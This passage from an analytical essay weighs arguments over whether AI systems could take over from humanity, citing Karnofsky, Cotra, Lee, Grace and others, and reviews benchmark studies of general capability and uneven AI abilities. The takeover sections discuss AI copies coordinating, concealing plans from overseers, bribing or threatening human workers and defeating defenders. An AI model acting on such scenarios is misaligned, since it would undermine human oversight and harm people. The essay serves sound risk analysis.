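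An initial population of a few million to a few tens of millions therefore looks more realistic than 300 million. The upper end of that range is several times the size of the American armed forces, but it would not rival humanity in numbers, which is the comparison Karnofsky relies on. The copies would probably need human help to grow to that scale.

### What AI would still need people for

AI systems that killed everyone could keep going only if they were already self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. In her January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she says the systems could at first add copies by compressing themselves into smaller models, but would later need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the power plants and buildings the chips need. The robots would also have to repair everything that wore out, including one another.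 Cotra says AI clearly couldn't do this when she wrote the post, but she thinks it might be able to within five years and more likely than not will be able to within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median guess is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

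Lee's main reason is the human body. Our hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. Bodies also last for decades and heal, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week may cost more than it earns. Even when the technology works, it spreads slowly. Six years before the conversation, Lee wrote that delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere. They still haven't, though they needed no major breakthrough.

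Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back more by poor software than by poor hardware. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and production could grow quickly if AI could control them well. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots, for example by designing tiny machines based on biology. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades.

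He also raises the problem of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that automating this work would be very profitable, so companies will train AI on it. AI might also learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be so large, because he expects that most routine work in these factories is already automated and people are there to handle repairs and unexpected problems.

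This dispute matters less for a takeover than for extinction. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow food and work in mines, and many seized power anyway. Cotra asks Lee to imagine an AI civilisation that keeps some humans as labourers, who wear cameras on their heads and get instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks the technology for this could exist a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

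Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers the AI would need. Cotra suggests it might manage with thousands. Lee thinks tens of millions is closer, because robots may do 99% of a job and still need someone on the spot for the last 1%, and the jobs are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile breaks down, for example, someone has to be there to fix it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed today, and wants researchers to track the number as it falls. If it fell to a few thousand, AI systems could get by with a small group they had bribed or threatened.

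If the number stays in the tens of millions, people could resist by stopping work. But they would have to act together, while AI systems, which might also control weapons, paid those who cooperated. A strike would also hurt the strikers if their food and electricity depended on AI by then. AI's dependence on people for physical work gives them something to bargain with, but doesn't guarantee that they would keep control.

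### Working against resistance

People who do ordinary jobs usually have permission to do them. Their colleagues help them, their employer tells them when they make mistakes, and a bad week rarely ends the project. AI systems attempting a takeover would have to hide what they were doing from people who would try to shut them down. They could not practise the whole takeover beforehand, and they might not get another attempt if they failed.

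Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), point out that a chess program can learn by trying a move, seeing what happens and returning to the same position, but nobody can reset the real world. If every step of a long plan might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the goal and learning from it falls exponentially with the number of steps. A success rate per step that is good enough for a job may therefore be much too low for a takeover. A plan with 20 steps works only 12% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

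One reply is that most of the steps in a takeover would be ordinary work. AI systems could learn to make money, run companies and find security flaws in the course of their jobs, and a failed attempt to rent a server would not necessarily alert anyone. Karnofsky expects them to behave most of the time, as people planning a revolution usually avoid doomed attacks and wait for a good opportunity. The final seizure of power would be the only step they could not practise, but people planning a coup can't practise it either, and some coups succeed.

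This reply works better for AI systems that can adapt to unexpected events. In January 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly, which made them less successful on long, open-ended projects. If that weakness lasted, AI could do a great deal of paid work and still be bad at conspiring to take over.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI would have much of an advantage in strategy, however clever it became. Weather forecasters with powerful computers do far better than simple rules over a few days, but they lose this advantage over longer periods because the weather becomes unpredictable for everyone. Politics and business may be similar. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army tests in which future chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and future doctors about 1.2, although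 the executives went on to earn three times as much. They argue that leaders should have scored much higher if long-term decisions depended mainly on processing information.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence, because medical schools select students for academic ability, while companies may choose executives for their contacts, confidence or luck. But even if Barak and Edelman are right about planning, this weakens Bostrom's version of the argument more than Karnofsky's, which requires AI to have only adequate strategy combined with an advantage in numbers. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass people at hacking and software engineering. Unpredictability would still make a takeover risky for the AI, but it would also make it hard for people to know which opportunities to guard against. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one plan that works.

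### Defenders with AI of their own

The people resisting a takeover would also have AI. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans helped by AI systems that have only short-term ones, such as writing a program or checking a design. For example, defenders could use such tools to prove that important software has no exploitable flaws. Grace (2022) similarly says in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human ability grows as tools improve. An AI that made pictures by itself would easily have outpaced an artist in 2015, but by late 2022 the artist could use an image generator and might nearly have kept up.

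Whether this is enough depends partly on how much the human contributes. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would no longer help. A commenter on Grace's post likewise argues that two AI systems working together would beat a human working with one. Grace thinks having to use a separate tool hurts people most when they need to act quickly. The delay may not matter much in a large project such as designing a weapon, but it might in a fast-moving cyberattack.

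Defenders would also have to trust their AI. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous when the systems people turn to for help are part of the takeover, because people would then lose their tools when they most needed them. Barak and Edelman think developers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a dangerous system, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Easier checking would help with a mathematical proof or a piece of code, but less with advice about whether a neighbouring country's AI was planning an attack.

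If defenders have reliable AI of similar quality to the attacker's, and more of it, professional skill does not look sufficient for a takeover, because the attacker would have to defeat that AI as well as humans. The attacker could still win through surprise, or because defenders were slow to protect their systems.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky assumes without argument that AI systems would coordinate with one another. He mentions in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Critics say that many companies and countries would have AI and so would keep one another in check. He answers that this won't help if all the AI systems join forces against humanity. That is true, but it assumes that the systems would join forces, which the critics doubt.

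Conspirators usually have to worry about informers. Suppose each AI copy that hears about a plan has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 10,000 copies know, there is a 63% chance that at least one reports it, and if 100,000 know, exposure is almost certain. Under these assumptions, a takeover that needs millions of willing participants looks very difficult.

Copies of the same model, however, have the same training and may respond to a proposal in the same way, so perhaps none of them would report it. This would remove one of the main obstacles human conspirators face. The copies' similarity could also help defenders, who could test one copy with the proposal and learn how millions of others were likely to respond. Different instructions and experiences might make copies behave less alike, and models from rival companies would have different training.

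Grace doubts other parts of the case for AI risk but expects advanced AI to coordinate better than people do. However, AIs that can coordinate well may not want the same outcome. Two copies of an AI might exchange information perfectly while one works for a bank and the other for the police. The sufficiency premise therefore requires either that the copies share aims as well as communicate well, or that a single group of copies is large enough to win without the rest.

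### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, question whether ability leads to power. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. For example, an AI can't give itself permission to run a power station by improving its own design. They think keeping control through such limits isn't particularly hard and doesn't require solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

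Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, replied that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be close to the limit of what is possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability is distinctive because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology. They think trained teams with fairly simple software can already extract most of the useful information in the available data.

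If the prediction about persuasion is correct, AI would find it harder to recruit the human allies Karnofsky describes, but it might still recruit some. Someone who rents a building to an anonymous client for a good price is acting in what looks like their own interest, and so is a company that lets AI manage its servers because the AI is cheaper than staff. Outside limits work only as long as people maintain them, and competing firms and governments have reasons to relax them. The sufficiency premise is therefore more plausible the more control people have already given to AI.

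Grace argues against expecting a somewhat superhuman AI to produce better weapons than a whole society, because what organised humans can do depends on knowledge and institutions built up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

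This is a good argument against a takeover by one clever machine, but Karnofsky's scenario already involves AI on the scale of a society. Ten million copies would be a hundred Manhattan Projects by headcount, and Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking AI can do is what matters. The copies could also read much of what humanity has written down. They would still lack much of what the Project had, such as uranium, factories and the authority of a government at war. AI systems may not be able to own property, vote or keep their wages, and people may be unwilling to trust them with important positions. They would have to get around these disadvantages before their numbers helped them much.

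There is also little evidence that greater intelligence wins such contests by itself. Elephants, for example, are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. In his chapter, Bostrom traces human dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such power.

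Grace's last comparison is with corporations, which pursue goals, employ thousands of researchers, programmers and strategists, and can do things that no individual can. None of them has taken over the world. If professional skill in large numbers were enough, one might expect a company or an army to have done it already. Karnofsky could point out that his AI population would be a thousand times larger than Google. A company is also restrained by its staff, who have families outside it and can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. AI copies might do none of these things, and a company that replaced its staff with them would lose that restraint.

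## Statistical evidence that AI abilities rise together

If the generality premise is right, AI systems that are better at one kind of work should usually be better at others too. Researchers can check this by comparing many systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They generally find that a single number for each system accounts for at least half of the differences in scores. They disagree about why, and few of the benchmarks have much to do with AI research, hacking or strategy.

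### How to find a general factor

The method comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explained why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. To look for something similar in AI, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The example table here uses invented scores.

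| Model | Bookkeeping | Hacking | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 65 | 35 | 8 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 11 |
| D | 95 | 65 | 14 |

They then rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. All three correlations in the invented table are 1.

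The next step is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. Dividing the variance of this component by the total variance of all the columns gives the share it explains. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, which is zero or more, then

share explained = (1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

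With five benchmarks, the first component explains 20% of the variance in scores if the benchmarks are unrelated, 84% if every correlation is 0.8, and 100% if every correlation is 1. Researchers usually call this component a general factor when all its weights are positive, because a better score on any benchmark then raises it.

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it first sets aside the variation unique to each benchmark, so the percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable. With either method, researchers can decide how many dimensions to keep by running the same calculation on random numbers and ignoring any dimension no larger than chance would produce.

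A general factor can't show that an AI is good enough to do a particular job. In the invented table, one component explains all the variation, but the best model scores 95 at bookkeeping and 14 at strategy. Rescaling the columns removes the difference between an easy test and a hard one. Even if two abilities were perfectly correlated across models, AI could reach a professional level at one many years before the other.

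### What the studies found

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a study of how 591 language models scored on 12 tests. Later studies cover fewer but more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses public scores for 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses 19 models that each had scores on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) draws on a public leaderboard that includes four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work.

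| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Some of Zhu's 96 "models" are the same model with different reasoning settings. For comparison, Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the usual share for tests of human ability.

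The research group Epoch AI got a lower figure, about half, from a wider set of benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* lists the weights in the first component, which are all positive and fairly similar. The largest weights are for benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, programming exercises and competition mathematics.

Epoch AI has also compared how benchmarks rank models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

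Zhu's study bears most directly on the takeover argument because it tests whether the ability to do paid work is separate from other abilities. One of its four work benchmarks, GDPval, consists of professional tasks from many occupations. The other three test work at a computer's command line and multi-step tasks like those a customer service agent might do. Scores on the work benchmarks correlated with scores on academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

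Zhu also hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted AI models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors beat the average only with the best-fitting kind of statistical model, and both predictions were easier because the eleven included the other work benchmarks. Even so, whatever makes a model score well on other tests seems to account for most of the differences in scores on the work benchmarks.

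These correlations give a rough value for ρ, the correlation between an AI's abilities at any two jobs in the earlier toy model. If ρ is about 0.7, the AI's general level has to rise by 1.5 units for it to go from doing half of all jobs to 99% of them, which is between the figures for the two values of ρ considered earlier. Random errors in benchmark scores tend to make correlations look weaker than they are, so the true value of ρ could be higher, but there are also reasons to think it is lower.

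### Why the correlations may be too high

Comparing models from 2019 with models from 2025 will produce high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. These correlations would not mean that the benchmarks depend on the same ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to look more closely related.

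One remedy is to check whether a model that is unusually good at one thing for its release date is also unusually good at others. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of that drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no drop.

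Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between scores on a public leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48. If ρ were 0.48, gaps between jobs would last about twice as long as if it were 0.8.

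Whether to make these adjustments depends on the question. Kearns wanted to measure distinct capabilities, and a factor that mostly reflects size doesn't help with that. But if larger models are better at everything, a larger model built to do office work will also be better at hacking, as the generality premise predicts. The trend over time is harder to interpret, because it may mean that one kind of progress improves every ability or that developers have worked on every ability separately.

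Krakauer also found that the general factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure fell to 80% for models released in the next six months, and to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

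The last figure comes from only four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so we can learn very little from 64%. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The best models were also approaching full marks on some of these tests by then. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities remain as closely related. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has a single dominant factor.

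Other problems would remain even with thousands of models. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, so the models may share strengths and weaknesses that AI built another way would not have. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that they can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. If they do this for all the popular benchmarks at once, scores will rise together even if the skills have little in common. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores. To reduce this problem, Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

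### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but this is rare. Old models have no scores on new benchmarks, and nobody runs new models on tests that have become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used this formula:

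score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below should score 12%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. This lets researchers compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

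Ho and colleagues began with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced that Epoch AI had added seven more benchmarks to the index.

The formula assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues call this assumption obviously false and say they made it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained 81% of the variation on average. On a logarithmic scale, a model's capability score also explained 85% of the variation in its time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI becomes unreliable at it.

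The formula makes some consistent errors. Anthropic's Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images.

The index estimates how difficult each benchmark is, which correlations do not show. If a hacking benchmark is harder than an office benchmark, AI should reach half marks on it later. But half marks may be far above or far below what an employer would expect from a professional, and the index does not include any people for comparison.

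In September 2026 another group of researchers published a version that added nine groups of people, from average members of the public to committees of experts, and gave every test-taker four ability scores instead of one. A single score can't rank people and AI correctly on every test, because most people score almost perfectly on some abstract and visual puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

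The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks that require many actions) and older question-answering tests. They estimated that the best models had passed every human group at scientific knowledge, were about level with skilled non-specialists at agentic work, and were still behind experts at abstract puzzles. AI has therefore passed human level at different times on different abilities, even though its scores on most benchmarks rise together.

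The agentic group includes both the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, and a demanding software engineering test. This supports part of the generality premise, because models that are better at ordinary freelance work also tend to be better at software engineering, one of the main skills needed for AI research and hacking.

These results depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Their calculation produced one consistent set of abilities only after they assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family is usually better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places, especially for agentic work. Four abilities predicted missing scores much better than one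 did, though this may be partly because the data included people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by increasing that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

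AlphaGo could only play Go, but language models trained to predict the next word in ordinary web text outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch's own evidence for the contingent world is the second component in its analysis. It gives positive weight to benchmarks where a model has to operate a computer or act over many steps, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had put a lot of effort into coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

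This is weak evidence. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the Claude models at the top were from 2024 and 2025. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training is a better reason to believe in the contingent world. But the spending could also fit the deep world, if practice at one job improves performance at many others.

The two worlds may correspond to different stages of training. Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026), who is Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining from its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A common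 source for the abilities acquired at this stage would help explain why one number is so useful. But loss leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says includes writing code and solving science problems. If more progress now comes from reinforcement learning, correlations among older models may overstate how closely abilities will be related in future.

In a deep world, a company that trained its AI only to be a better lawyer, accountant and nurse would also make it better at hacking and strategy, whether or not it wanted to. Progress across ordinary jobs would then be a good warning that AI was becoming able to take over, although AI might still master the harder jobs later.

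Even if AI improved only at skills that somebody paid to develop, an AI that could do most jobs would probably have been trained in both hacking and AI research, because both are valuable. Companies want AI that can find flaws in their software before criminals do, and AI developers want to automate their own research. It is less clear that AI would learn the strategy needed to take over. Businesses would pay for help with business plans, and armies for help with military ones, but there is no market for plans to seize power from humanity, so the AI would have to transfer what it had learned from more ordinary planning.

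So the generality premise could be true in practice even if the contingent reading is correct. The main difference is that developers could choose to leave out hacking or military planning and still sell an AI that did most other work, provided nobody else added the missing training.

### How to tell them apart

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they have not seen in training, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. They should in a deep world, but in a contingent world there is no reason to expect a generally better model to do better at something no developer has worked on. Outsiders do not know what was in the training data, however, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which could make unusual skills look more separate than they are.

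Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box unnecessarily. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule it has to discover, and the rule changes without warning.

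Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in a deep world. But scores on Raven's matrices, when given as images, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. They did seem to correlate with scores on another test of abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both. Visual reasoning may be a partly separate ability, and it could matter more for manual work than for hacking or planning.

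Ten models are too few to settle the question. The tests may also be too familiar, since Raven's matrices date from 1938 and card sorting from the 1940s. The models' training data probably includes a good deal about how to do them, even if it doesn't include these particular versions.

A developer could run a better test, because it knows what it trained its model on. It could leave a whole kind of work out of reinforcement learning, train the model on everything else, and measure how much the model improved at the omitted work. If the model improved about as much as it would have with practice, that would support the deep reading, while little improvement would support the contingent one. For the test to be useful for the takeover argument, the omitted work would have to be one of the three jobs or something very similar. Hacking would be a poor choice on its own, because almost any training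 in programming is also partly training in hacking, so the developer would need to try strategy as well.

### Are the three jobs in the data?

Most of the evidence for a general factor comes from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Neither Krakauer's five benchmarks nor Zhu's twelve test hacking or strategy, although some of the work benchmarks in Zhu's study require planning over several steps.

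The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more of the abilities relevant to the argument, including hacking (Cybench and ExploitBench) and AI research (PostTrainBench). But these are three of 59 benchmarks, so a model could do badly on all of them and still have a high overall score. Researchers would have to look at the scores on these benchmarks separately to find out whether the three jobs follow the general factor.

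Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks into a separate hacking index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. This doesn't show that hacking had improved faster than other abilities, because a model can be ahead of the trend in many abilities at once.

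Comparing open and closed models is more informative. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed one is available only through its developer. If hacking ability followed general ability, open models should be about as far behind closed ones on a hacking index as on a general one. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models were an average of four months behind on the general index. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they were six to seven months behind at hacking in October.

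The difference could mean that developers of closed models have put extra work into hacking, or that open developers have put in less. It could also come from using different models and dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a separate comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, a range that overlaps with both of Epoch's figures. Hacking ability therefore seems to follow general ability to within a few months, at least among leading models that can already program well.

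There is nothing comparable for strategy. The nearest benchmarks in Epoch's index are games: chess puzzles, a collection called BALROG, and EBR-bench, which uses the game Earthborne Rangers. These require a model to think ahead, but not to win over allies, hide its intentions or guess how a rival government will react. Even if scores on these games closely followed the general factor, they would be weak evidence about whether an AI that can do most jobs could also plan a takeover. Researchers could learn more by giving many models the same negotiation exercises and war games, with opponents who adapt, and checking how well the index predicts which models win.

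## Evidence that AI abilities are uneven, and why

Better models tend to be better at almost everything, but they could all still be excellent at one job and poor at another. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Because of it, AI might do most paid work and still lack an ability it would need to take over. It might also become dangerously good at hacking and AI research while it is still bad at most ordinary jobs.

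Researchers noticed that AI abilities are uneven before there were language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning, which people find hard, took relatively little computation, while basic perception took a great deal. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which did well on complex language tasks but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

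In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors published a field experiment with management consultants. As *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts, AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. How hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. The modern name for this unevenness comes from the experiment, which called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

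### Putting a number on it

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measure jaggedness against people. Humans are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as humans counts as smooth. The first step is to compare the model's score on each task with human scores:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i, limited to the range from −C to C

Here x_i is the model's score on task i, μ_i is the human average and σ_i is the standard deviation of human scores. A z_i of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. The limit C, which might be 3, stops one vastly superhuman skill from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of these limited scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

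J = √( (1/N) · Σ(z_i − z̄)² )

An index of 0 means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task, so a model that was terrible at everything could still score 0.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

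| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores on them. It fell because Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% of the puzzles and had little room left to improve at mathematics.

Two tasks can't show whether AI in general is becoming smoother, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. The human groups also differ, since people who enter a mathematics competition are much better at mathematics than most. And because both tests have a maximum score, a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47 whatever its real abilities were.

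Even a good index would not show where an AI is weak, which matters most to the takeover argument. An AI weak only at reading charts could have the same J as one weak only at strategy, but only the second would be unable to do one of the three jobs. The full profile of scores is therefore more useful than the index.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record. The researchers first gave six models, most of them from 2024, parts of a standard IQ test for adults. Five scored in about the top 1% of people on verbal comprehension, and five scored in the bottom 1% on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures. The researchers then wrote harder tests and gave them to six successive Gemini models. In one test, the models had to work out which shapes would balance a set of scales. It has two versions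 with the same underlying algebra, one in words and one in pictures.

| Model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Finding what is missing from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models have an architectural bias towards language, and that making them larger may not be enough to overcome it. Their newest results do not fit this conclusion well. The gap on the algebra test grew to 33 points and then disappeared, and the score for finding missing parts, which they describe as largely stagnant, rose by 16 points between the last two models in the table. Each test has only 39 to 49 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a weakness that seemed built in mostly disappeared within a few generations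 of models.

### Easy questions, asked many times

A model can also be uneven on a single question, getting it right once and wrong when asked again, and average scores can hide this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with questions that people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

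The Google researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the same logic. Each question and its variants formed a family. Later they dropped every family if fewer than three out of four people could solve its original question, removed other families that were ambiguous or had errors, and cut one variant from each of the rest. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

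On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Gaps between models were also wider. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

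About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. This share is high partly because 58% of the questions included pictures, but longer reasoning also did little to help with those questions. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 points on vision questions. People did best on the vision questions and worst on the mathematical ones, while models did the opposite, much as Moravec would have expected.

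These results don't show that AI is less reliable than people. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer repeatedly. If mistakes were random, a person who was right 91% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that a model had already answered wrong, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

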